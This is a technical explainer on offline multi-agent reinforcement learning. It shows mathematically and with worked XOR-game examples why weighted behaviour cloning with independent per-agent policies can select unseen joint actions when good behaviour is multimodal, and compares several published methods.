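# Why weighted behaviour cloning can select out-of-distribution joint actions when the optimal policy is multimodal

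## Background: learning a policy from recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and gathers no new experience during training. This suits settings where records are plentiful and a half-trained program could do damage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) mentions robotics, logistics and operations research.

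Weighted behaviour cloning is a common last step in learning a policy from recorded behaviour. It trains a controller to imitate the recorded actions, and to imitate the better ones more strongly. When several agents act together and each has its own controller, every agent can copy a good recorded action, yet the combination may appear nowhere in the record.

### Two robots and a log

Suppose two mobile robots carry goods through a warehouse, and the operator has kept a log of past shifts. Researchers use a simulated version of this task called the Robot Warehouse. In the variant that *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each robot sees only the 3 × 3 patch of floor around it and has five commands for moving and loading. The team earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing otherwise, and a collision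 ends the run.

Amazon Robotics trained *DeepFleet* (2025), a set of models that predict robot movements, on logs from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) used offline reinforcement learning to train controllers for conveyors rather than robots. Their data were 65,088 samples from an Amazon warehouse's history, with one decision every 15 minutes. They estimated from held-out logs that their best controller would achieve about 23% more long-run reward than the logged behaviour, but no live trial has confirmed this.

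In the two-robot example, a state, s, describes where the robots, shelves and orders are at one step. An action, a, is what an agent does in that state, and a joint action, (a₁, a₂), combines the actions both robots take at the same step. The reward, r, is the score for that step. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The dataset, D, is a list of records (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the state that followed. The behaviour policy, μ, is the policy that produced those records. If several teams with different habits produced them, μ is a mixture of their policies.

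Three further quantities measure how good a state or action is. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the policy picks the first action as well. Their difference is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If the robots average 3 more deliveries from a junction, and 3.5 when they first turn left, then turning left has an advantage of 0.5.

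### From copying to weighted copying

Plain behaviour cloning ignores rewards. It treats the log as a set of worked examples and looks for the policy parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable:

maximise over θ: Σ log π_θ(a|s), summed over all (s,a) in D

Behaviour cloning is ordinary maximum likelihood. If the policy is flexible enough to treat each state separately, its action probabilities in each state match the recorded frequencies. Suppose the data contain 100 records of one robot at a junction, of which 60 are left turns, 40 are right turns and none are reversals. The cloned policy then turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.4 and never reverses, even if right is the better turn.

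To do better than the log without straying from it, one can maximise expected value and charge a price for departing from μ. At each state s the problem is

maximise over π: Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α · KL(π ‖ μ)

where KL(π ‖ μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. It is zero when they agree and infinite as soon as π gives any probability to an action that μ never takes. The number α is the temperature, the strength of the pull towards the data. Bui, Nguyen and Mai (2024), in *ComaDICE*, spell out the extremes for a closely related objective: at α = 0 only reward matters, and at very large α the problem turns into imitation.

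Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive the solution from a hard limit on the divergence, with the temperature appearing as the multiplier on that limit. The algebra is the same with the penalty written in directly. Hold Q fixed, add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero:

Q(s,a) − α log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − α − λ = 0

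Only the logarithm contains π, so rearranging gives

π∗(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

with Z(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) making the total one. Putting the advantage in place of Q changes nothing, because V(s) is the same for every action in the state and cancels.

Suppose Q is 1 for left and 2 for right at the junction. With α = 10, the solution is close to the log, at 0.58 left and 0.42 right. With α = 1 it is 0.36 and 0.64, and with α = 0.25 it is 0.03 and 0.97. Reversing has probability zero at every temperature, even with a Q-value of 1,000, because the solution is multiplied by μ, which is zero for reversing. The ideal solution therefore never selects an action outside the data. If a trained policy does, the remaining step must be the cause.

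That step is to fit a policy that can actually run, usually a neural network π_θ, to the formula for π∗. The usual choice is to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(π∗ ‖ π_θ), averaged over the states in the log. Only the part −Σₐ π∗(a|s) log π_θ(a|s) depends on θ. Substituting the formula for π∗ turns this into an average over μ, and the log already consists of samples from μ. So the training objective is

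maximise over θ: Σ exp(A(s,a)/α) · log π_θ(a|s), summed over all (s,a) in D

which is behaviour cloning with a weight on each record. Peng and colleagues leave Z(s) out of it. That is harmless for the choice among actions in any one state, since Z(s) only affects how much one state counts against another.

The forward divergence, KL(π∗ ‖ π_θ), is large when the fitted policy gives little probability to something the target does often. The reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π∗), is large when the fitted policy puts probability where the target has none. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the forward divergence because it needs only the records, while the reverse requires the probability of arbitrary actions under the behaviour policy μ, and hence a separate model of μ.

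### The methods that use it

Weighting actions by an exponential of their return goes back at least to reward-weighted regression (Peters and Schaal, 2007). Advantage-weighted regression (AWR, 2019) subtracts a fitted state value from the return, so that each action is judged relative to its state. It also caps very large weights. AWAC (2020) computes the advantage from a learned Q-function instead of observed returns, which makes better use of old data. Implicit Q-learning (2021) learns values by evaluating only actions in the dataset, which is called in-sample learning, and then fits the policy with the AWR objective.

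*OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) computes the weights differently. The weight for a state-action pair is the frequency with which the optimal policy would visit that pair, divided by the pair's frequency in the data. Lee and colleagues describe weighted cloning as one way to use these ratios, but report that it works poorly in practice because few records overlap with what the optimal policy does, so they use the reverse divergence instead. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents OptiDICE with the simpler weighted cloning as its last step for continuous actions.

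(Symbols vary from paper to paper. Peng and colleagues call the temperature β, whereas in implicit Q-learning β is its inverse. Here α is always the temperature, and a small α means sharply unequal weights.)

This last step, which turns learned values or weights into a policy that can run, is called policy extraction. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) count weighted cloning among the most widely used extraction methods. They found that following the gradient of the Q-function, with a cloning term to keep the policy near the data, did as well as or better than weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The tasks were all single-agent, so the result concerns how fully each method exploits a value function and does not address coordination.

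Much of the recent interest comes from robotics, where large vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tunes such models on fixed demonstrations with an AWAC-style weighted loss plus some plain imitation. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, extracts policies for folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It avoids weighted regression because that method discards or heavily discounts much of the data. Instead, it trains the model on all the data and adds an input that marks whether an action was better than usual. In more theoretical work, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still uses AWR to extract policies that steer towards a given goal, to avoid evaluating a value function on unseen actions.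 *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights but imitates improved actions near the recorded ones.

### Why each agent gets its own policy

The derivation holds for any number of agents, so we can treat a as a joint action and fit a single policy to whole combinations. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five commands each have 25 joint actions, while ten robots have nearly ten million. A single policy over combinations also requires every robot to receive information about what the others are about to do at every step, which a warehouse radio link may not support.

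The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use any information, including the full state and every agent's actions, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own information. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, says these methods are the most common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and that they are attractive because they scale and need no communication at run time. Many of them use value decomposition, which builds the value of a joint action from separate values for each agent.

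Decentralised execution dictates the form of the policy. Any joint policy for two agents can be written as π₁(a₁|s) · π₂(a₂|s,a₁), where the second agent's choice depends on the first's. If the second agent cannot see that choice, the dependence has to go, and what remains is a factorised policy:

π(a₁,a₂|s) = π₁(a₁|s) · π₂(a₂|s)

For ten robots this means ten short lists of five probabilities in each state. (When the robots see only part of the floor, each policy depends on that robot's own history of observations instead of on s.)

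Even with this restriction, a factorised policy can achieve as high a return as any decentralised policy. Amato notes that cooperative problems of this kind always have a deterministic optimal joint policy, and a deterministic joint policy factorises trivially because each robot does its own part. However, a factorised policy cannot randomise between coordinated combinations of actions. A log may well contain such a random mixture, which is how fitting each robot's policy independently can break coordination.

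### Where several modes come from

Suppose the two robots meet at a crossing that only one can pass at a time. The two good joint actions are (go, wait) and (wait, go). If both go, they collide, and if both wait, they waste the step. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a minimal version of this problem called the XOR game, in which two players each pick A or B and score 1 only if their picks differ.

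A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and a distribution with several separate peaks is multimodal. If the log holds (go, wait) on half the occasions and (wait, go) on the other half, the behaviour policy at the crossing has two modes. An action or joint action is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is absent or very rare in the data for that state. Here (go, go) is OOD even though each robot goes half the time, so checking each robot separately would find nothing unusual. Learned Q-values are least reliable for OOD actions.

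Qiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, trace multimodal logs to three causes. The most basic is that a task can have several equally good solutions. In their example, two robots must go to the same apple, and either of two apples will do. Agents that learn together by live trial and error typically settle on one apple because each adapts to what the other is already doing, but agents that learn from a log can't adapt to each other this way.

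Recorded behaviour can also look multimodal because the log treats agents as interchangeable. Suppose robot 7 always passes the crossing before robot 12, but the log omits their serial numbers. The data will then contain both orders in what looks like the same state, even though the robots follow one strict rule.

The remaining cause is that people pool logs from different teams, some expert and some not, because data are expensive. The day shift may give way by moving left and the night shift by moving right. Both conventions work, but the recorded state may not indicate which one was in use.

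Weighting helps when one team's habit is worse, because its records get smaller weights and a low enough temperature nearly removes that mode. It has no effect on the balance between equally good habits. Under π∗, the ratio between the probabilities of two joint actions is their ratio under μ times exp((Q − Q′)/α), where Q and Q′ are their values, and this factor is 1 when the values are equal. So if the log splits evenly between two equally good joint actions, (go, wait) and (wait, go), the target that the two separate policies must imitate also splits evenly, whatever the value of α.

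## The mathematical argument: what independent policies lose

At the warehouse crossing, the target policy π∗ assigns equal probability to (go, wait) and (wait, go), so each robot goes half the time. If both robots match this frequency but decide independently, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter of the time. Applying weighted cloning to each robot separately produces exactly this pair of policies.

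### OptiDICE with several agents

Matsunaga and colleagues work through the problem for OptiDICE, the method whose weights compare how often the optimal policy and the log visit a state-action pair. They extend it to a team in the most direct way. Training first finds one number per state, ν(s), which approaches the optimal state value as α shrinks. Since ν depends only on the state, the huge number of joint actions causes no trouble at this stage. The weight on a joint action then follows from the reward and the values of two successive states:

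w(s,a) = exp[(r(s,a) + γ·E[ν(s′)] − ν(s))/α − 1] = d∗(s,a)/d^D(s,a)

Here E[ν(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and d∗ and d^D are the frequencies of the pair of state and joint action under the optimal policy and in the data. A weight of 2 means that the pair occurs twice as often under the optimal policy as in the data.

These weights are not yet a policy. Learning w as a function of the state and the joint action would bring back the exponentially large set of combinations, so Matsunaga and colleagues fall back on weighted cloning, one agent at a time:

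for each agent i, maximise over πᵢ: Σ w(s,a) · log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), summed over all (s,a) in D

The weight depends on the whole joint action, but the logarithm contains only agent i's part of it. Each agent therefore learns how often its own actions occur in good joint actions, but not which actions the other agents took with them.

Matsunaga and colleagues write that this step can give "an arbitrarily bad policy" if the optimal joint policy is multimodal. Their example is the XOR game, where the two players must pick different actions, with a log that contains (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A). At a low temperature, the weights nearly remove (A,A), and π∗ splits evenly between the other two. Each player's fitted policy then gives A and B probability ½ each, so all four combinations have probability ¼, including (A,A), which the weights had nearly removed, and (B,B), which was never in the log.

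They give no proof of "arbitrarily bad", and the XOR game alone does not establish it, since players who pick at random still score half the time. The claim does hold if the rewards can vary. The data contain no record of (B,B), so its penalty cannot affect the weights, and its probability stays at ¼ however large the penalty is. A penalty of M points lowers the average score by M/4, and M can be arbitrarily large.

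### The closest independent policies

The general result needs only a few lines. Fix one state and leave it out of the notation. Let π∗(a) be the target probability of the joint action a, and let π∗ᵢ(aᵢ) be agent i's marginal, which is the total probability of all the joint actions in which agent i takes aᵢ. Let q(a) = q₁(a₁) · … · qₙ(aₙ) be any factorised policy. Weighted cloning minimises the forward divergence KL(π∗ ‖ q). Multiplying and dividing by the product of the marginals inside the logarithm gives

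log[π∗(a)/∏qᵢ(aᵢ)] = log[π∗(a)/∏π∗ᵢ(aᵢ)] + Σ log[π∗ᵢ(aᵢ)/qᵢ(aᵢ)]

and averaging both sides over π∗ gives

KL(π∗ ‖ q) = KL(π∗ ‖ ∏π∗ᵢ) + Σ KL(π∗ᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

The first term on the right does not contain q. Each term in the sum is at least zero, and is zero only when qᵢ equals π∗ᵢ. So the product of the marginals is the unique best factorised policy.

The proof also applies when the components are not robots. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) contains the same result for language models that fill in several pieces of text at once, and *Discrete-WAM* (2026) contains it for a model that predicts several future pieces of one agent's action in parallel.

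The term that remains after the best possible fit can also be written with entropies:

KL(π∗ ‖ ∏π∗ᵢ) = Σ H(aᵢ) − H(a)

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The total correlation, a quantity that goes back to Watanabe (1960), is the sum of the individual actions' entropies minus the entropy of the joint action. *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) uses it to measure what independent sampling loses. At the crossing, each robot's action has one bit of entropy. The joint action also has only one bit, because one robot's action determines the other's. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so independent policies lose one bit of information, which specifies whose turn it is.

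This term does not depend on q, so training cannot reduce it. More data make the estimates of the marginals more accurate, and a better optimiser reaches them sooner, but both bring the team closer to the policy that collides a quarter of the time.

Trained networks do behave this way. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) study pathfinding for large groups of robots and call the loss the "decentralized factorization gap". In their smallest test, two agents start at opposite ends of a corridor one cell wide and must swap places. They trained five independent copies of each of three existing methods on this scenario alone, then drew 1,000 joint actions from every copy. All three methods spread their joint actions almost evenly over the four outcomes, so only about half were valid.

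These methods learn by plain imitation, which is weighted cloning with equal weights. They also let the agents exchange messages before acting. That could help if the agents used a message to settle who goes first, but each agent still draws its final action separately after the messages arrive. Vyaltsev and colleagues point out that communication changes what each agent knows, but separate draws lose any remaining dependence between the agents' actions.

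The proof simplifies by treating each state separately. In a large task the log may contain most states only once, and a policy that memorised every state would copy a single mode in each. But a neural network gives similar outputs in similar states, so a "state" in this argument is a group of situations that the network treats alike. If one crossing in the log shows (go, wait) and a nearly identical one shows (wait, go), the network will tend to learn the mixture. Partial observation has a similar effect, because an agent that cannot distinguish two situations has to average over them.

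### More agents, more ways to mix

Now let π∗ have two modes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, that differ in every agent's action. Each agent's marginal gives probability p to its part in the first mode and 1 − p to its part in the second. Since the agents choose independently, all n of them follow the first mode with probability pⁿ and the second with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case some agents follow one mode and some the other:

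P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Agents (n) | Possible mixed joint actions | P(mixed) at p = ½ | P(mixed) at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.875 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 0.998 | 0.651 |

An even split is the worst case, but a large team still often mixes conventions when the split is uneven. If π∗ follows one convention 90% of the time, ten independent agents mix the two conventions 65% of the time. The total correlation is (n − 1) · h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For an even split, this is n − 1 bits.

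Only the agents whose actions differ between the modes count towards n. If two of ten robots meet at a crossing and the other eight do the same thing either way, the row for two agents applies. However, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of separate choices. If all ten robots meet in pairs at five crossings, and each pair faces its own even choice, the chance that all five pairs coordinate is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

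Qiao and colleagues prove a version of this result for continuous actions. Their game has one state, each of n agents picks a number between 0 and 1, and the two equally good joint actions are all zeros and all ones. Policies learned independently each pick 0 or 1 with probability ½, so the joint policy has 2ⁿ modes of probability 2⁻ⁿ instead of two modes of probability ½. The total variation distance between the target and the fitted policy, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is then 1 − 2^(1−n).

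This is the P(mixed) formula at p = ½. The two policies differ most in the probability that the agents mix the modes, which is zero under the target. The two quantities also agree for other values of p, because the fitted policy gives each complete mode less probability than the target does (pⁿ instead of p, for example), so all its excess probability is on mixed joint actions. In an appendix, Qiao and colleagues compute a KL gap of (n − 1) log 2 for the same target, which is the total correlation in nats.

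They call the proposition a "minimal illustration" and do not offer it as a general claim about continuous tasks. It relies on policies that can split their probability between two separate points, which the widely used Gaussian policy cannot do.

They also state a corollary for K modes, in which the fitted policy spreads over Kⁿ joint actions and the total variation distance approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. If the K modes are equally likely and differ in every agent's action, the fitted policy puts 1 − K^(1−n) of its probability on joint actions that mix modes, or 0.963 with three modes and four agents. The corollary omits the condition that the modes differ in every agent's action, but it needs it. If the modes differ for only two agents, adding agents who act the same way in every mode doesn't change the total variation distance.

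In an intermediate case from *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), exactly one of N agents should act, and the target distribution is uniform over the N ways of choosing which one. Any two of these modes differ in just two agents' actions. The paper proves that no set of independent policies can match this target. Under the product of the marginals, each agent acts independently with probability 1/N, so exactly one acts with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). That is 0.5 for two agents and 0.387 for ten. As N grows, it falls towards about 0.368, so the team's failure rate levels off at about 63%.

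### A guarantee that holds only among independent policies

ComaDICE also learns each agent's policy by weighted cloning, with weights that depend on the joint action. Bui and colleagues prove that the product of these separately fitted policies is an optimal solution of the global problem, which fits the whole joint policy at once. This result may seem to contradict the argument above.

The proof is correct. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the global objective splits into one term per agent, and maximising each term separately maximises the total.

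But Bui and colleagues restrict the global problem to products of local policies. The product of the marginals is the best of these, as the KL decomposition also shows. The proposition does not limit how far this product lies from π∗, and that distance is the total correlation. In their introduction, they describe the result more broadly, as a proof that the global optimal policy is equivalent to the product of the local ones. If the global optimal policy means π∗, that is true only when π∗ factorises.

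The crossing shows how an optimal solution to the cloning problem can be a poor way to act. Suppose the log splits evenly between (go, wait) and (wait, go), and compare three pairs of policies by the average log-probability that they give to the recorded joint actions, which is what cloning maximises:

| Policies | Coordinated joint actions | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot goes half the time | 50% | −1.39 |
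| Robot 1 goes 90% of the time, robot 2 waits 90% of the time | 82% | −2.41 |
| Robot 1 always goes, robot 2 always waits | 100% | −∞ |

The objective ranks the three pairs in the reverse of the order an operator would want. The pair that never fails gets the worst possible score, because half of the records contain a joint action to which it gives probability zero. An optimiser that returns the first pair is working correctly, because that pair has the best possible score.

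The harm comes from combining a forward fit, which has to cover every mode, with independent policies, which cannot cover two coordinated modes without also covering the mixtures. The forward divergence is not harmful by itself, since a joint policy whose agents can depend on one another would fit π∗ exactly and never mix the modes. The weights do not cause the problem either, because they come from the joint action and are exactly right in every example so far.

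### Why the reverse divergence settles on one mode

If the policies must stay independent, the other thing to change is the direction of the divergence. The reverse divergence averages over the fitted policy's own actions:

KL(q ‖ π∗) = Σ q(a) · log[q(a)/π∗(a)]

For the two-mode target, this divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to a mixed joint action. If robot 1 sometimes goes and sometimes waits, then whatever robot 2 does, one of robot 1's two actions will combine with it into a mixed joint action. So the divergence is finite only if each robot always takes the same action and the two actions belong to the same mode. It then equals log(1/p), where p is the target's probability for that mode. The divergence is therefore smallest at the more probable mode, or at either mode if the two are equally probable.

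This solution gives up the other mode entirely. Qiao and colleagues consider that acceptable, because a policy can act well without expressing every good way of acting.

The same preference holds when the bad joint actions are rare rather than impossible, and real targets seldom contain exact zeros. Suppose π∗ gives 0.495 to each coordinated joint action and 0.005 to each of the other two. If each robot independently goes half the time, the forward divergence is 0.92 bits, the lowest that any independent pair can reach. The reverse divergence is 2.33 bits, compared with 1.01 bits for a pair that commits to one mode. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that generate several tokens at once. Independent draws that preserve every marginal can have a small forward divergence but a large reverse one, and can produce incoherent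 combinations fairly often.

The reverse divergence helps only if it compares joint policies. If each robot minimised the reverse divergence to its own marginal, it would match that marginal exactly, going half the time and waiting half the time, as in the forward case. The joint version does not split into a separate problem for each robot, because log π∗(a) depends on every robot's action. The agents have to adapt to one another during training, which is why Matsunaga and colleagues update one agent at a time against the current policies of the others.

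Not all experiments favour mode-seeking methods. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared advantage-weighted regression with BRAC, which follows the gradient of a learned Q-function with a penalty for leaving the data. They describe the weighted method as covering all modes while staying "strictly in-distribution". BRAC concentrated on single modes but selected actions outside the data, and even small deviations severely reduced performance.

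Two features of that comparison explain much of the apparent conflict. The argument for the reverse divergence takes π∗ as given, whereas BRAC relies on a Q-function that may be badly wrong just outside the data. BRAC's penalty also compares each agent only with its own part of the data, so it does not penalise two ordinary actions for forming an unseen combination. In the XOR game, weighted regression can keep each agent's actions within the data and still produce joint actions outside it. The same paper acknowledges that unseen combinations can arise when every individual action is plausible. Which error is larger in a given task cannot be derived mathematically, since it depends on how good the value estimates are and how strongly the data mix different conventions.

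### When independence does no harm

The total correlation is zero exactly when π∗ equals the product of its marginals. The simplest case is a target that puts all its probability on one joint action, so each agent's action is certain.

Several modes can be harmless too. Suppose two robots work in separate aisles, and each can pass a pillar on the left or right. The target has four modes, but every combination of the robots' choices is one of them, so choosing independently loses nothing. "Multimodal" is therefore a slightly loose description of when weighted cloning fails, because the failure requires that what is good for one agent depends on what another does.

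Dependence between the agents' actions does not always lead to unseen joint actions. Suppose π∗ gives 0.4 each to (A,A) and (B,B), and 0.1 each to (A,B) and (B,A), so its total correlation is 0.28 bits. Independent policies make all four joint actions equally likely. Those frequencies are wrong, but the log contains all four.

Independent policies can select a joint action that never appears in the log if each agent's part of it was recorded separately. This can happen even when there is a single best joint action, because at any temperature above zero π∗ keeps a little probability on the inferior recorded ones, and independent policies can mix actions from different ones. Lowering the temperature shrinks this risk towards zero, but not the risk that arises when two joint actions are equally good and mixing them produces an unrecorded one.

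## Exact calculations in two-player games

The XOR game has only four joint actions, so we can calculate the result of weighted cloning exactly. AB denotes the joint action in which player 1 picks A and player 2 picks B. The reward is 1 for AB and BA, and 0 for AA and BB.

If the log contains AB and BA equally often, each of the four joint actions has probability ¼ at every temperature, so the average reward falls from 1 to ½, as it does at the warehouse crossing.

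### When sharper weights raise the risk

Now suppose the log contains AA, AB and BA in equal shares, for an average reward of ⅔, so that only BB is out-of-distribution. Let w = exp(1/α) be the weight of a successful record relative to an AA record. The target policy π∗ gives AB and BA a probability of w/(1 + 2w) each. Each player picks B in only one of the three kinds of record, so this is also the probability, b, that a fitted player picks B:

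b = w/(1 + 2w), P(BB) = b²

The values in the table follow from these definitions, without any training. The last column shows the penalty XOR game, a harsher version in which the reward for BB is −2.

| Temperature α | P(AA) | P(AB or BA) | P(BB) | Average reward, XOR | Average reward, penalty XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain cloning) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.488 | 0.178 | 0.488 | 0.131 |
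| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.498 | 0.219 | 0.498 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.248 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |

Sharper weights raise the probability of the unseen joint action, BB, from 1/9 to 1/4. The AA records are poor examples, but they make each player pick A more often, which makes BB less likely. As the weights remove those records, each player's probability of picking B rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

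In the ordinary game the average reward rises slightly, so someone who tracked only the score would conclude that the weights were helping. In the penalty game the average reward falls from 2/9 to 0. At every temperature in both games, the fitted team does worse than the log it learned from.

If the reward for BB is −M instead of −2, the average reward is 2b − (M + 2)b². This is 4/9 − M/9 for plain cloning and ½ − M/4 for very sharp weights, so sharp weights do worse when M is above 0.4. At M = 100, the averages are about −10.7 and −24.5. Both averages fall without limit as M grows, because M does not affect the policies.

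### Near-ties

Exact ties are a special case, so the next example gives AB a reward of 2 and BA a reward of 1. The log contains only these two joint actions, so AA and BB are unseen. If the target assigns probability p to AB, the fitted players choose AA or BB with total probability 2p(1 − p). The table gives this probability for a log split evenly between AB and BA, and for one in which BA, the worse mode, makes up 90% of the records.

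| Temperature α | Unseen joint actions, even log | Unseen joint actions, 90% BA |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain cloning) | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

When the log contains AB and BA equally often, sharpening the weights steadily reduces the probability of out-of-distribution joint actions towards zero. When the log contains mostly BA, sharpening the weights first increases that probability, because the target passes through an even split as it shifts from mostly BA to mostly AB. A moderate temperature can therefore be worse than a very high or very low one.

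The result depends only on the ratio of the value gap to the temperature α. To keep unseen joint actions below 1% with an even log, α must be less than the gap divided by about 5.3, which gives the better records roughly 200 times the weight of the others. A gap of 0.01 would need α below 0.0019. At that temperature, a record elsewhere in the same task that was better than another by a full point would get about 10²³⁰ times its weight. So a single temperature can't resolve every near-tie in a task where some gaps are large.

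Errors in a learned Q-function can break ties between equally good joint actions. If it rates one of two such actions 0.1 higher, a temperature of 0.02 makes the players choose that one almost always. This is harmless, but it requires a temperature well below the size of the errors, and at such a temperature the errors also determine the choice between actions that are not equally good.

### Six methods in the penalty game

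Matsunaga and colleagues ran six methods on the penalty XOR game with four logs: {AB}, {AB, BA}, {AA, AB, BA} and all four joint actions. Besides plain cloning, OptiDICE with weighted cloning, and their own AlberDICE, they tested three methods that work differently:

- ICQ (implicit constraint Q-learning) uses value decomposition.
- OMAR trains each agent separately and treats the other agents as part of the environment.
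- MADTKD first trains a "teacher" on joint actions, then trains each agent to copy its own part of what the teacher does.

With the log {AA, AB, BA}, they reported these final policies. The average rewards in the last column follow from the probabilities.

| Method | P(AA) | P(AB) | P(BA) | P(BB) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| OptiDICE with weighted cloning | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
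| MADTKD | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ICQ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| OMAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| AlberDICE | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plain cloning row matches the calculation to within rounding, and the OptiDICE row matches its low-temperature limit. MADTKD gives the same result because its last step also splits a joint policy into separate ones.

When the log contained only AB, all six methods chose AB. With {AB, BA}, OMAR also found a good joint action, but ICQ chose AA, which is not in that log. Only AlberDICE, which updates the agents in turn, chose AB or BA with all four logs.

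*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with five random seeds. Plain cloning earned 0.23 on {AA, AB, BA}, where the calculation gives 0.22, and 0.00 on {AB, BA}, where it gives exactly 0. OMAR again earned −2.00 on {AA, AB, BA}. AlberDICE and the paper's own method, which also updates agents in turn, both earned 1.00 on every log tested.

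These experiments confirm that real implementations behave as the algebra predicts, which is unsurprising in a game with four outcomes. The algebra for weighted cloning does not explain why ICQ and OMAR did even worse, choosing BB every time instead of a quarter of the time.

### Why value decomposition chooses BB

The simplest form of value decomposition comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which adds up one value per agent:

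Q(a₁,a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂)

Suppose we fit a sum of one term per player to the log {AA, AB, BA}. The reward is 0 for AA and 1 for AB, and the two differ only in player 2's action, so player 2's term must be 1 higher for B than for A. Comparing AA with BA gives the same result for player 1. The sum therefore fits all three records exactly and predicts a reward of 2 for BB, the highest of the four joint actions. The true reward for BB is −2, but the fit doesn't reveal this error because BB isn't in the log.

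ICQ combines the agents' values more flexibly than by adding them, but the same reasoning applies as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total. AB has a higher total value than AA, so player 2 must prefer B to A. BA also has a higher total value than AA, so player 1 must prefer B too. Each player then picks B, which gives the joint action BB.

The additive version also explains ICQ's other failures. With {AB, BA}, the predictions for AA and BB must add up to 2, the same total as for AB and BA. Unless both are exactly 1, one of these unseen joint actions has a higher predicted value than either recorded one. With all four joint actions in the log, no sum can fit the rewards of 0, 1, 1 and −2. The least-squares fit predicts 1 for AA, 0 for AB and BA, and −1 for BB, so the players choose AA. No joint action is out-of-distribution in this case, and the values are wrong because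 a sum can't represent an action that is good only when the other player chooses a different one.

Wrong values of this kind also affect weighted cloning. If each player's cloning weights came from its own value instead of the joint action's value, the probability of BB with {AA, AB, BA} would be 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.97 at α = 0.2. With weights based on the joint action, it never exceeds 0.25. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change in OMIGA, another value-decomposition method. OMIGA earned 0.21 on this log, about the same as plain cloning, but converged to BB when they relaxed the constraint that kept it near the data.

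### Why independent training chooses BB

OMAR has no joint value to misestimate, because each player learns from its own actions and the team's reward. In the log {AA, AB, BA}, player 1 picks A twice, for rewards of 0 and 1, and B once, for a reward of 1, so A appears to be worth ½ and B 1. Player 2's records give the same averages, so both players switch to B. The average for B is accurate if the partner plays A, as it did in the log whenever the player picked B, but the partner is changing its policy too.

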